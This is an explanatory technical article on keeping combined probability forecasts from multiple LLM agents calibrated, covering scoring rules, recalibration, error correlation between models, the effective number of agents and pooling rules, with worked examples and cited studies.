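# Preserving calibrated uncertainty when combining judgments from multiple AI agents

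## What calibrated uncertainty means for a group of agents

An agent is a running instance of a large language model (LLM), a program that produces text, together with its instructions and any tools it can use, such as a search engine. Developers often set several agents to work on one problem. For example, a medical system might have three agents read the same patient's case, or a forecasting service might ask ten agents how likely a central bank is to cut interest rates. The system combines the agents' judgments into a single answer for the user, often with a number for how confident it is. That number is useful only if it matches how often answers given with that confidence are right. This is harder to achieve for a group than for one agent, because the right level of confidence depends on how the agents' judgments relate to one another, which can't be determined from their separate answers.

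The agents usually work in a panel or a chain. In a panel, they answer the same question in parallel, and a rule combines their answers. In a chain, each agent's output becomes the next agent's input. For example, one agent finds documents, another summarises them, and another writes the recommendation. A panel's combined answer can be overconfident if the rule counts three answers that repeat the same source as three separate confirmations. In a chain, uncertainty can be lost when one agent passes its work to the next, for instance when a summary drops the word "probably".

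Suppose one agent in a chain assigns a probability of 0.80 to a contract being genuine, and the next agent treats that as certain and assigns 0.90 to its reading of a clause. The 0.90 holds only if the contract is genuine, so the probability that both judgments are right is 0.80 × 0.90 = 0.72. *Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents* (Oh, Park and colleagues, 2026) makes the general point for a single agent that works over many turns with users and tools. It argues that most existing methods estimate the uncertainty of the final answer and ignore the uncertainty that built up in earlier steps, including any ambiguity in the original request.

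### Calibration and resolution

A probability forecast assigns an event a number between 0 and 1, such as 0.70 for rain tomorrow. One dry day does not refute that forecast, but a long record can show whether the forecaster is calibrated, meaning that about 70% of the claims given 70% prove true, and likewise at every other level. An overconfident forecaster states probabilities closer to 0 or 1 than the observed frequencies justify. For example, claims given 95% might come true only 80% of the time. An underconfident forecaster states probabilities that are too far from 0 or 1.

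A forecaster can easily be calibrated without being useful. Suppose it rains on 40 of 100 days. A forecaster who states 0.40 every morning, which is the base rate (how often the event happens overall), is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide whether to carry an umbrella. A second forecaster states 0.70 on 50 of the days, when it rains 35 times, and 0.10 on the other 50, when it rains 5 times. This forecaster is also calibrated, but has resolution too, which is the ability to separate events that happen from events that do not. A panel needs both calibration and resolution. Moving every forecast towards the base rate may well repair the panel's calibration, but it reduces resolution.

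### Three scores and a scale

The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 0.80 scores (0.80 − 1)² = 0.04 if the event happens and 0.80² = 0.64 if it does not. Over the 100 days above, the base-rate forecaster averages 0.24 and the rival 0.15, so the Brier score rewards resolution as well as calibration. Statisticians can split the score into parts that measure each.

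Log loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. A forecast of 0.80 has a log loss of 0.22 if the event happens and 1.61 if it does not. The two scores differ most on confident mistakes. When an event given 0.99 fails to happen, the Brier score is 0.98, close to its maximum of 1, while the log loss is 4.61 and would grow without limit as the forecast approached certainty. Under both scores, a forecaster does best on average by stating the true probability.

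Expected calibration error (ECE) measures calibration alone. It sorts forecasts into bins of similar probability, takes the gap in each bin between the average forecast and the observed frequency, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of forecasts. Suppose 60 forecasts average 0.90 and 45 of those events happen (75%), while 40 forecasts average 0.60 and 22 happen (55%). The gaps are 0.15 and 0.05, and the ECE is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.11. In *Two Heads Are Better Than One*, a study of combining forecasts from weaker language models, Peng, Luo and colleagues (2026) use ten bins of equal width and caution that a lower ECE need not mean a lower Brier score. For example, the two rain forecasters both have an ECE of zero but different Brier scores. ECE is also biased in small samples.

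Log-odds are a scale for expressing probabilities. An event with probability p has odds of p/(1 − p), and its log-odds are the natural logarithm of those odds. A probability of 0.80 therefore has odds of 4 and log-odds of 1.39. A probability of 0.50 has log-odds of zero, and lower probabilities have negative log-odds. The same change in probability changes the log-odds more near 0 or 1 than near 0.50. Going from 0.50 to 0.51 adds 0.04, while going from 0.98 to 0.99 adds 0.70. The scale is useful because independent pieces of evidence add up on it.

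### Three agents and one event

If three agents assign probabilities of 0.70, 0.80 and 0.90 to the same event, the average is 0.80. Whether that is a good estimate depends on how the agents arrived at their probabilities.

Suppose the agents began from an even prior, meaning that before looking at anything they all gave the event 0.50. Each then examined evidence that the others never saw. Suppose also that this evidence was independent in the following sense: for someone who already knew whether the event would happen, one agent's evidence would give no clue to another's. The evidence moved the agents' odds from 1 to 7/3, to 4 and to 9. By Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating probabilities, independent shifts of this kind multiply. The combined odds are 7/3 × 4 × 9 = 84, which is a probability of 84/85, or 0.988. (On the log-odds scale the same sum is 0.847 + 1.386 + 2.197, about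 4.43.)

The group is now far more confident than its most confident member. *Updating on the Credences of Others* (Easwaran, Fenton-Glynn and colleagues, 2016) calls this effect synergy and defends it on the grounds that separate sources that each give a claim some support give it more support together than any one of them does alone. The paper criticizes simple averaging because an average can never be higher than the highest number that goes into it.

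Suppose instead that all three agents read only the same report. Their numbers differ only because they weighed it differently, so multiplying their odds would count the report three times. *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling* (Dietrich and List, 2014), a survey of the theory, favours a geometric average here, one of several rules for combining probabilities. The product of the agents' odds is 84, and its cube root gives combined odds of 4.38, or a probability of 0.81. In the survey's own example, every climate expert on a panel gives a probability of 0.90. The panel's combined probability should also be 0.90 if the experts share all their information, but higher if each of them started from a much lower probability and reached 0.90 on private evidence.

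The group's probability depends on the agents' prior as well as their evidence. *Opinion pooling under asymmetric information* (Dietrich, 2004) derives the general formula for members with separate evidence and a common prior. For three agents, the group's odds are the product of the individual odds divided by the square of the prior odds. Each agent's odds already include the prior, so the product counts it three times, and the division removes the two extra counts. If the prior was 0.90, an agent that now reports 0.70 must have found evidence against the event. When all three agents have found such evidence, the group's probability is lower than any of theirs.

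| What the three agents share | Combined odds | Justified probability |
|---|---|---|
| A prior of 0.20 | 84 ÷ (1/4)² = 1,344 | 0.999 |
| A prior of 0.50 | 84 ÷ 1² = 84 | 0.988 |
| A prior of 0.80 | 84 ÷ 4² = 5.25 | 0.84 |
| A prior of 0.90 | 84 ÷ 9² = 1.04 | 0.51 |
| All their evidence | cube root of 84 = 4.38 | 0.81 |

Three reports of 0.70, 0.80 and 0.90 can justify a combined probability anywhere from 0.5 to nearly 1, and no rule based only on those numbers can be used to determine the right value.

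Real panels mostly fall between the pure cases, and Dietrich and List set the intermediate ones aside for simplicity. Agents built on the same model share their training and often their search results, yet they may follow different leads. It can also be unclear whether two agents have used the same evidence. Easwaran and colleagues give the example of two people who sort newly hatched chicks by sex and cannot explain how they do it. Looking at the same chick, one gives a probability of 0.70 that it is male and the other gives 0.90, but for all they know they are responding to different cues. The same could be true of two agents that read one long file. A list of what each agent read is therefore a poor guide to how far their judgments overlap, and the designer of a panel has to examine the pattern of their errors.

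### Probability, spread and vote share

People describe a panel's confidence with three numbers and often treat them as interchangeable. The first is the panel's probability, which is its combined forecast. The second is the spread among the members, usually the standard deviation of their forecasts. The third is the vote share, the fraction of members that back the leading answer. In the running example, the probability is 0.81, 0.988 or another value, depending on what the agents share. The spread is 0.08, and the vote share is 100% if each agent votes for the side it thinks is more likely.

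If the members of a panel say 0.51, 0.52 and 0.53, they all think the event is more likely than not, and their estimates are close together. Anyone who treated agreement as confidence would trust this panel more than one whose estimates varied more, although the event is close to a coin toss if the members share their evidence. The average probability also doesn't show how much the agents disagree. An average of 0.80 can come from three agents that all say 0.80 or from agents that say 0.60, 0.85 and 0.95, and someone deciding whether to investigate further would want to know which. *Counterfactual Graph for Multi-Agent LLM Calibration* (2026) defines the panel's answer as the one most agents chose, and treats the probability that this answer is correct as a separate quantity that the system must estimate.

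In *Consensus and Uncertainty in Economic Prediction*, Zarnowitz and Lambros (1987) used surveys in which forecasters of American output and inflation gave both a single best guess and a full probability distribution. The spread of the best guesses was generally narrower than the individual distributions, especially at short horizons, so it understated the uncertainty the forecasters themselves reported.

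*Uncertain and Asymmetric Forecasts* (2024) explains how that can happen in surveys of this kind. If one averages the members' distributions, the variance of the result equals the members' average variance plus the variance among their central forecasts. Spread measures only the second term. The identity also holds for yes-or-no events, where a forecast of p has variance p(1 − p). In the three-agent example, the averaged forecast of 0.80 has a variance of 0.16. Of that, 0.153 comes from the members' own uncertainty and 0.007, about 4%, from their disagreement.

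Spread and uncertainty can even move in opposite directions. *Information Divergence and Endogenous Evolution of Asymmetric Information* (2026) presents an economic model in which all forecasters' information grows stale at the same rate. Their forecasts drift towards the same long-run average, so the spread shrinks while each forecaster's real uncertainty grows. The economic model is not about LLMs, but a panel of copies of one LLM may well show the same effect, because the copies share a training cutoff.

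Low spread sometimes goes with small errors, but the reason may have little to do with the panel. Ramdowar (2026), in *When AI Advisors Agree*, examined 928 forecasts of three-month asset returns by a council of seven AI "frameworks", all running on Google's Gemini models. The average error rose from 10.31 percentage points in the quarter of forecasts with the least disagreement to 21.05 in the quarter with the most. Between the same two groups, the error from simply forecasting no price change rose similarly, from 9.89 to 21.15. The council disagreed more about volatile assets, which are hard for anyone to forecast, and its agreement was no clear sign of extra skill. The study examined the platform of Ramdowar's own company. Because the forecasts are returns rather than probabilities, the result is evidence about what spread signals, but it doesn't measure calibration.

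Vote share is the most tempting substitute, because it already looks like a percentage. Singer, Arab and colleagues (2026), in *On the Calibration of Crowdsourcing Aggregators*, work out what it would take for the share to be a calibrated probability. In their example 100 voters answer 40 multiple-choice questions. On 20 of the questions the leading option draws 60% of the votes, and on the other 20 it draws 80%. Calibration then requires the leading option to be right on about 12 questions in the former group and 16 in the latter. (In the example it is right on 12 and 15, a miss that could easily be chance.)

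The share of votes for an answer need not match the probability that the answer is right. If 101 voters independently answer yes-or-no questions and each is right 60% of the time, the leading share will usually be around 60%, but the majority will be right about 98% of the time. Singer and colleagues prove that, as a crowd of independent voters grows, its vote share becomes calibrated only if the voters' average accuracy is 100%. Across 39 human-labelled datasets, they found that vote shares were mostly underconfident. They had only two datasets with language models as voters, and the ECE of the vote share was about 2% on one and 9% on the other.

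Their proof assumes independent errors. When voters share their mistakes, the vote share can also be too high. Mehta (2026), in *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, ran the same agent repeatedly on 200 questions that require several steps of research, using four models. When three runs all gave the same answer, a vote share of 100%, that answer was right 87–88% of the time for Llama 3.1 70B, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, and 73% of the time for Gemini 3 Pro. Agreement was still informative for the first three models, whose unanimous answers were more accurate than a single run by 6 to 14 percentage points. But the designer would need to convert votes to probabilities separately for each model.

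Even a table that converts final vote counts into probabilities can miss differences in accuracy. In *Multi-agent LLM consultation increases agreement but weakens it as a deferral signal*, Nguyen, Kieu and colleagues (2026) had three agents answer questions from the American medical licensing exam, read a shared summary of their analyses, and vote again. When the agents agreed both before and after reading the summary, the system's answer was right 81–94% of the time, depending on the model. When they began with a two-to-one split and ended unanimous, it was right 58–63% of the time. Both groups finished with three votes out of three, so such a table must assign them the same probability. Distinguishing them requires the votes from before the exchange.

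## Collecting the agents' probabilities and measuring how much their errors overlap

To find out whether agents share mistakes, a developer needs a record of the probabilities each agent gave on its own for questions whose answers later became known. The same model can give very different probabilities depending on how the developer obtains them.

### Asking, counting and reading token probabilities

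The simplest method is to prompt each agent for an answer and a number from 0 to 100 for how likely that answer is to be right. For a future event, the agent gives only the probability that it will happen. Researchers call the result verbalized confidence. The method works with any model and adds almost nothing to the cost.

A developer can instead run the agent repeatedly on the same question and use the leading answer's vote share as the confidence, a method called self-consistency. Each extra run takes as much compute as the original, and a small number of runs gives only a rough estimate. *PathFM* (2026), a paper on forecasting by sampling many possible futures, gives the variance of such a share as p(1 − p)/m, where p is the answer's true frequency and m is the number of independent samples. If p is 0.80, the standard deviation with ten runs is 0.13.

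Counting answers across runs also works badly for questions about the future. An agent that thinks a rate cut is 70% likely will answer "yes" on nearly every run, so the share of "yes" answers will be close to 100%. For these questions, it makes more sense to ask for a probability on each run and average them.

Language models write in small units of text called tokens, and they compute a probability for every possible next token. A developer with access to those probabilities can see how likely the model was to write "yes". This requires no extra computation and has a firmer theoretical basis than a number the model writes down, but Oh and colleagues point out that most frontier models do not consistently expose the probabilities. The method also has a problem with reasoning models, which write out a long chain of working before they answer. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment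 More Than Correctness* (2026) argues that their uncertainty is spread along the whole chain, so the final answer token reflects only a small part of it. Once the working has concluded "yes", the model is very likely to write "yes" as its answer.

Token probabilities also depend on the text that comes before the answer. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (Kim and Kang, 2026) took the answers that five open models gave to questions from four datasets and measured each answer's token probability twice, once after the bare question and once after the prompt that had originally produced it. The average probability was 0.149 after the bare question and 0.732 after the original prompt. It was below the model's accuracy in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and dataset after the bare question, and above it in all 20 after the original prompt.

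The ranking of the answers changed too. AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, rose from 0.57 to 0.76 (0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect). A developer who uses token probabilities should therefore read them after the prompt that produced the answer, and keep that prompt fixed.

Combining a model's stated confidence with a count of how often its runs agree works better than using either alone. Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026), in *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, tested three mid-sized open models on 17 tasks. On the mathematical tasks, the confidence stated in a single run gave an AUROC of 0.71. Averaging stated confidence over eight runs raised it to 0.81, and counting agreement over eight runs gave 0.79. Averaging the two measures gave 0.84 with two runs. The combination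 also did better in science and the humanities, by smaller margins. AUROC measures only ranking, so the combined score still has to be converted into a probability.

### How far off the numbers are

Stated confidence can be far too high on hard problems. In August 2026, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra list 100 open problems in geometric analysis to which it assigned at least a 50% chance of success, with a probability for each (*Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, 2026). They excluded problems that had already been solved or were stated incorrectly, leaving 87. The model's average stated probability was 0.617, but it solved 9, about 10%. Its Brier score of 0.351 was worse than the 0.25 it would have earned by assigning 0.50 to every problem.

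The model's probabilities were still informative. It solved 4 of the 17 problems it rated at 0.75 or higher, compared with 5 of the other 70. The design probably exaggerates the overconfidence, since a model that chooses its own problems will tend to choose ones where it overestimates its chance of success, but that is unlikely to account for a gap of 50 percentage points.

The model gave those probabilities before it tried the problems. *CALIBER* (2026) points out that confidence stated before any reasoning is an estimate of whether the model will solve the problem, while confidence stated afterwards is an estimate of whether the answer it gave is right. A panel should not mix these two kinds of estimate.

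On easier questions, some models are overconfident and others underconfident. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) put 200 unpublished four-choice questions to 15 models. Brier scores ranged from 0.103 for Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview to 0.367 for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Five models did worse than the 0.1875 that someone would score by guessing at random and stating 25% confidence each time. Flash-Lite was heavily overconfident on questions about physical situations and about the wording of books. Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident in all four question categories.

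An acceptable average can also hide large errors at particular levels of confidence. In *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026), GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 each had an ECE of 0.12, but in their worst bins stated confidence and accuracy differed by 0.50 and 0.75. (A bin with few answers can produce a gap like that by chance.)

Useful probabilities are even harder to get from agents that work through long tasks. Oh and colleagues tested verbalized confidence on a benchmark of simulated customer service, where an agent talks to a user and changes records in a database. The AUROC for predicting success ranged from 0.52 to 0.69 across two models and two kinds of task, and the low end is hardly better than guessing.

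Averaging more runs doesn't fix miscalibration. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) averaged the stated confidence of all runs that gave the majority answer. The expected calibration error (ECE) was still 17.6% on questions like those in the training data and 30.5% on unfamiliar ones.

The practical choice for most panels is to ask each agent for a probability after it answers, repeat this a few times, and treat the average as a raw score.

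### Recalibrating each agent on resolved questions

The usual way to turn a raw score into a usable probability is Platt scaling, which adjusts the agent's log-odds with a slope and an intercept:

new log-odds = a × (stated log-odds) + b

A slope a below 1 pulls forecasts towards 0.50, which corrects overconfidence, while a slope above 1 pushes them away from it. The intercept b shifts every forecast up or down to correct agents that say "yes" too rarely or too often. Suppose the fit gives a = 0.6 and b = −0.2. A stated 0.95 has log-odds of 2.94, which become 0.6 × 2.94 − 0.2 = 1.57, or a probability of 0.83. A stated 0.50 becomes 0.45, and a stated 0.10 becomes 0.18.

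The designer fits a and b by minimizing log loss on resolved questions, meaning those whose outcomes are known. This is ordinary logistic regression with the agent's log-odds as the only input. The designer then has to test the fitted correction on other questions. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) tested each forecast with a correction fitted to all the others. Because those could include forecasts of the same question made on different dates, the paper warns that its estimates may be optimistic.

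Recalibration helps some agents much more than others. In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026), Platt scaling lowered the Brier scores of four untrained models by 0.077 to 0.102, but those of three trained models by only 0.001 to 0.007. The models' ability to rank outcomes barely changed, as expected, because a correction with a positive slope keeps forecasts in the same order. Platt scaling can therefore repair an agent's calibration without improving its resolution.

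A single correction may not suit every kind of question. The system in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* tended to be overconfident on questions from Polymarket, a prediction market, and underconfident on questions from DBnomics, a database of economic statistics. Its correction therefore uses one slope and one intercept for all questions and adds an offset for each source, with a penalty that keeps the offsets small where data are scarce.

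Copying a correction from another system is risky. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) took a slope of √3, about 1.73, from earlier work and applied it to the average forecast of its own ensemble. The Brier score worsened from 0.1517 to 0.1542. With very few resolved questions, it may be better to leave the forecasts uncorrected. The forecasting system in *When Do Language Models Add Value?* (Tiwari, Bandaru and Ji, 2026) does not recalibrate until it has 150 past forecasts with known outcomes.

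### Storing first-round forecasts before any exchange

First-round forecasts are those that agents make before they see one another's output. The system should save them before any exchange, because nobody can reconstruct them afterwards. If one agent moves from 0.40 to 0.75 after reading another's argument, the 0.75 doesn't show what the agent concluded from its own evidence.

Tiwari and colleagues measured how much information can disappear this way. They gave four language models 4,974 resolved questions for which a market, a crowd or a statistical model had already produced a forecast. When the models forecast without seeing it, combining their forecasts with the existing ones could lower the Brier score by 0.00153. When the models saw the existing forecast first, the possible gain fell by about half, to 0.00072. Both gains are small, partly because the models had no search tools and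 the existing forecasts were good.

Saved first-round forecasts also give a cleaner measure of how much the agents' errors overlap, because some of the agreement in later forecasts comes from the agents' discussion. A useful record includes the agent's model and version, its prompt, the documents it read, the time of the forecast, the raw probability and, eventually, the outcome.

### More runs or more models

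A designer who can collect ten forecasts per question could run one model ten times or ten models once each. Averaging repeated runs reduces the randomness in a model's output but leaves its systematic errors in place. Combining different models can reduce those errors too, as long as the models don't share them.

Climate scientists make the same choice when they plan simulations. *A Comparison of Uncertainty in AI and Dynamical Climate Ensembles* (2026) works out how differences between models and differences between runs affect an average over m models with n runs each. Adapted to forecasting errors, the variance of the average error is

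S + M/m + I/(mn)

where S is the part that all models share, M is the part particular to each model, and I is the noise between runs. Suppose each of the three is 0.01. A single forecast then has an error variance of 0.030. Ten runs of one model bring it down to 0.021, five models with two runs each to 0.013, and ten models with one run each to 0.012. No number of runs or models reduces S.

A few repeated runs are still often worthwhile. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) compared a single forecast with the median of five from the same model on 965 questions, and the median generally did better. But further runs soon add little. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) had models rate each item ten times and found that the ten ratings were worth between one and two independent ones. For the least repetitive model in one comparison,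 ten ratings were worth 1.81 independent ratings and twenty were worth only 1.89.

Feng, Htut and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Uncertainty*, found that a model can also give the same wrong answer across repeated runs of a question and then answer a rephrased version correctly. They attribute this to context that keeps the model from retrieving knowledge it has stored. Rewording the question between runs is therefore an easy improvement on repeating it exactly.

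### Computing the correlation of errors

The calculation needs resolved questions that every agent answered in the first round. For questions with a right answer, an agent's error is 1 if it was wrong and 0 if it was right. Suppose two agents are each wrong on 20 of 100 questions. If their errors were independent, they would both be wrong on about 4. If they are both wrong on 12, the correlation between their errors is (0.12 − 0.20 × 0.20) ÷ (0.20 × 0.80) = 0.5. The designer calculates this correlation for every pair of agents and takes the average, r.

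With few questions, the estimate is rough. If a pair's measured correlation is 0.6 on 100 questions, the 95% interval runs from about 0.46 to 0.71. For a whole panel, *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) uses the bootstrap, which redraws the questions at random with replacement thousands of times and recomputes the result for each draw.

The error of a probability forecast is the stated probability minus the outcome. Overlap has to be measured by correlating these errors, because agreement between the forecasts themselves is weak evidence that the agents make the same mistakes. In *LLM-SoccerArena* (2026), seven models' forecasts for 104 football matches had an average correlation of 0.943, but excellent forecasters would also agree closely because they would all be close to the truth.

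Agents' errors can be correlated even when no agent has made a mistake, because part of each error comes from chance in the outcome. If two agents both give a fair coin a 0.50 probability of heads, they will both be off by 0.50 in the same direction on every toss, so their errors will have a correlation of 1.

This matters for the most direct measurement on forecasts. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) put 568 resolved questions from the forecasting site Metaculus to GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all now older models, and found an average error correlation of 0.77. The paper's figures imply that the models' errors had a variance of about 0.163, of which about 0.125 was shared. The human crowd on Metaculus had a Brier score of 0.084 on the same questions, which can serve as an estimate of the error that nobody could have avoided. Subtracting 0.084 from both the total and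 the shared variance leaves a correlation of about 0.5.

That correction is only approximate, because it assumes that the crowd was calibrated and that the models knew nothing the crowd did not. The second assumption may not hold, since Spiro flagged 27% of the questions as ones whose outcomes the models had probably seen in training. Still, the correction suggests that the models shared a good deal of real error as well as luck. A designer who has market or crowd forecasts can make the same correction.

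### The effective number of agents

The average correlation shows how many independent agents a panel is worth. Suppose n agents have errors with the same variance, s², and every pair has correlation r. The variance of their average error is the sum of all the variances and covariances, divided by n². There are n variances of s² and n(n − 1) covariances of rs², so the result is

s² × (1 + (n − 1)r) ÷ n

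If the agents were independent, k of them would have an average error with variance s²/k. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of agents:

k = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)r)

For ten agents with r = 0.6, this is 10 ÷ 6.4, or about 1.6. As the panel grows, the effective number approaches 1/r and never exceeds it.

| Error correlation r | 3 agents | 10 agents | 100 agents | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
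| 0.2 | 2.1 | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5.0 |
| 0.4 | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 0.6 | 1.4 | 1.6 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.25 |

The formula comes from survey sampling, where statisticians use it for respondents who resemble their neighbours. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) notes that it describes the raw average error only if the agents' errors have equal variances. The formula also assumes that all pairs of agents are equally correlated. Kohli checked the effect of this second assumption by dividing the number of agents by the largest eigenvalue of the correlation matrix, which doesn't require it, and got almost the same answer (2.16 against 2.18).

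*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) shows that when errors are concentrated in a small group of agents, the average correlation can fall while the majority's decisions become less reliable. It is therefore worth checking the full correlation matrix for clusters before relying on the average.

### How much language models' errors overlap

Two studies examined language models as judges. Kohli gave nine models from seven developers 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The answer chosen by most of 100 human annotators counted as correct. Hossain and colleagues asked models to pick the better of two replies. Their main panel used five small open models, each with two styles of prompt, and they also tested three frontier models from different companies.

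| Panel | Task | Average error correlation | Effective number | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 open models, 2 prompts each | Picking the better reply | 0.21 | 3.5 | Hossain and colleagues |
| 9 models from 7 developers | Comparing sentences | 0.39 | 2.2 | Kohli |
| GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5, Grok 4.5 | Picking the better reply | 0.56 | 1.4 | Hossain and colleagues |
| GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro | Forecasting events | 0.77, including luck | 1.2 | Spiro |

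All nine of Kohli's judges were wrong together on 51 sentence pairs, while independent errors would have produced less than one such case. When the nine agreed, they were right 91% of the time, but equally accurate, independent judges would almost always have been right when they agreed. Some of this overlap could have come from hard items, which every judge is more likely to get wrong. But when Kohli shuffled each judge's errors among items of similar difficulty, the correlation between judges' errors fell from 0.39 to 0.06, which suggests that difficulty explains only a small part of the overlap. Some of the shared "errors" may also have been defensible readings, since a third of the items came from those on which the human annotators disagreed most.

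The effective number of judges measures how much a panel gains from having several members, not how good the members are, so a panel with weakly correlated errors can still be inaccurate. The three frontier models counted as only 1.4 independent judges, but their majority vote was right on 93% of 400 shared items. The ten-judge panel of small models was right on 60%, with ties counted as wrong.

Larger surveys find the same overlap in ordinary question answering. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models picked the same wrong option when both answered a multiple-choice question incorrectly. Among 71 models on one public leaderboard, the figure was 60%, compared with 33% for random picks among the three wrong options. Among 349 models on another, it was 42%, compared with 13%. One pair of models from different companies,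 with no publicly stated connection, chose the same wrong option on 99.9% of the questions both got wrong.

### What raises the overlap

Kim and colleagues found that models shared more errors when they came from the same company, had the same architecture or were similar in size. More accurate models also shared more of their mistakes, even after the researchers controlled for these factors.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) reached the same conclusion with a different measure in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*. Two models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions by chance alone, so their measure subtracts the agreement expected by chance. It also counts two different wrong answers as disagreement. They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in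 its group. Models in the more accurate groups were more similar, and question difficulty explained little of the trend.

Overlapping training data is the obvious possible cause of correlated errors. Spiro also suggests similar training on human feedback and the shared design of today's models, but did not test these explanations. Hossain and colleagues tested one method of preference training on three small models and found that it slightly lowered the correlation of their errors.

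Changing the prompt does little to reduce the overlap in errors. In Hossain and colleagues' main dataset, judges with the same prompt style shared no more errors than judges with different styles. Two copies of a model that differed only in the random seed used in training had correlations of 0.36 to 0.39, and adding the second copy to the panel raised the effective number by just 0.11.

Retrieved documents can also make agents' errors overlap, because agents that run the same search will read the same mistaken article. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) reports that giving each agent its own share of the evidence avoids herding, and recommends that evaluations state how much the agents' evidence overlaps. Spiro, Kohli, and Hossain and colleagues gave every model the same material to judge, so their figures do not show how much separate searches would help.

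The designer can also choose each model for what it adds to the others. Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, tried all 101 permitted ways of dividing five forecasts among five models on 113 Metaculus questions. The best combination used two forecasts from a model they had trained for forecasting and one each from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4. Grok 4 was the third most accurate model, but it was the hardest to replace. The best combination without it scored 1.7 points lower, on a scale where 100 is perfect and 0 is a constant forecast of 50%. Removing either GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro lowered the best score by less than 0.1 points, because each could largely replace the other.

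The study picked the winning team on the same 113 questions it used to score the teams, and it gives no confidence intervals, so the exact margins may not hold up. It also measured how much the models' forecasts differed, not how much their errors differed. But other results support the principle that a weaker forecaster can improve a stronger one. In Tiwari and colleagues' study, the best single model had a Brier score 25% worse than the recalibrated outside forecasts, yet combining the models with the outside forecasts improved on the outside forecasts alone by 3.35%. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) reports a similar gain from combining its forecasts with market prices.

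Estimates of overlap go out of date when the panel changes. Replacing a model with a more accurate successor may well raise the correlation between agents' errors, so the designer should measure it again on new first-round forecasts before relying on the old effective number of agents.

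## Choosing a rule for combining the probabilities

After saving the agents' first-round forecasts and recalibrating them where the data allow, the designer needs a rule for combining them into one probability. Common choices are the mean of the probabilities, the mean on the log-odds scale, the median, and a weighted combination with weights learned from past questions. These rules often give almost the same answer, but they differ a lot when one agent is much more confident than the rest. Averaging can also produce a poorly calibrated forecast from agents that are each well calibrated.

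### The rules on one example

The linear pool is a weighted average of the agents' probabilities. For n agents with forecasts p₁ to pₙ and weights w₁ to wₙ that add up to 1, the pooled probability is

p = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ

With equal weights, this is the ordinary mean. For the three agents from the first section, which gave 0.70, 0.80 and 0.90, the mean is 0.80.

The log-odds pool averages the agents' log-odds instead and converts the result back to a probability:

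ln(p/(1 − p)) = w₁ ln(p₁/(1 − p₁)) + … + wₙ ln(pₙ/(1 − pₙ))

With equal weights, this is the same as taking the geometric mean of the odds, as in the first section, and gives 0.814 for the three agents.

The median is the middle forecast, or the average of the middle two if the number of agents is even. Here it is 0.80.

Either pool can use learned weights. The designer finds the weights that would have scored best on resolved questions and uses them on new ones. If the three agents' weights were 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the linear pool would give 0.77 and the log-odds pool 0.78. Some methods also drop the requirement that the weights add up to 1, so that the pool can correct an overall bias in the forecasts.

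### When one agent is extreme

On forecasts as close together as these, the choice of rule hardly matters. Now suppose the third agent gives 0.001 instead of 0.90.

| Rule (equal weights) | 0.70, 0.80, 0.90 | 0.70, 0.80, 0.001 | 0.70, 0.80, 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Log-odds pool | 0.81 | 0.17 | 0.09 |
| Median | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

A probability of 0.001 has log-odds of −6.9, while the other two agents' probabilities have log-odds of 0.85 and 1.39, so the third agent outweighs them both. That is the right result if the third agent has strong evidence, such as an official notice that the organiser has cancelled the event. The log-odds pool also responds when that agent lowers its probability from 0.001 to 0.0001, which barely changes the mean probability.

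The mean limits each agent's influence. In a panel of three, one agent can move the mean by at most a third of the probability scale, however sure it is. The mean therefore suits a panel in which an extreme forecast is as likely to come from overconfidence as from evidence.

The median goes further and doesn't depend on how far away the outlier is. An agent that misreads the question and forecasts the opposite event will report 0.001 instead of 0.999, and the median protects the combined forecast from this kind of error. But the median is still 0.70 when the third agent is the only one that has found the cancellation notice.

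A forecast of exactly 0 forces the log-odds pool to 0 whatever the other agents forecast, unless one of them gives exactly 1, which makes the formula undefined (Peng and colleagues use 0.5 in that case). The usual remedy is to limit forecasts to a range, such as 0.01 to 0.99. These limits can matter as much as the choice of rule. With a lower limit of 0.01, the pool of 0.70, 0.80 and 0.001 rises from 0.17 to 0.31.

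### Shared evidence and merged outcomes

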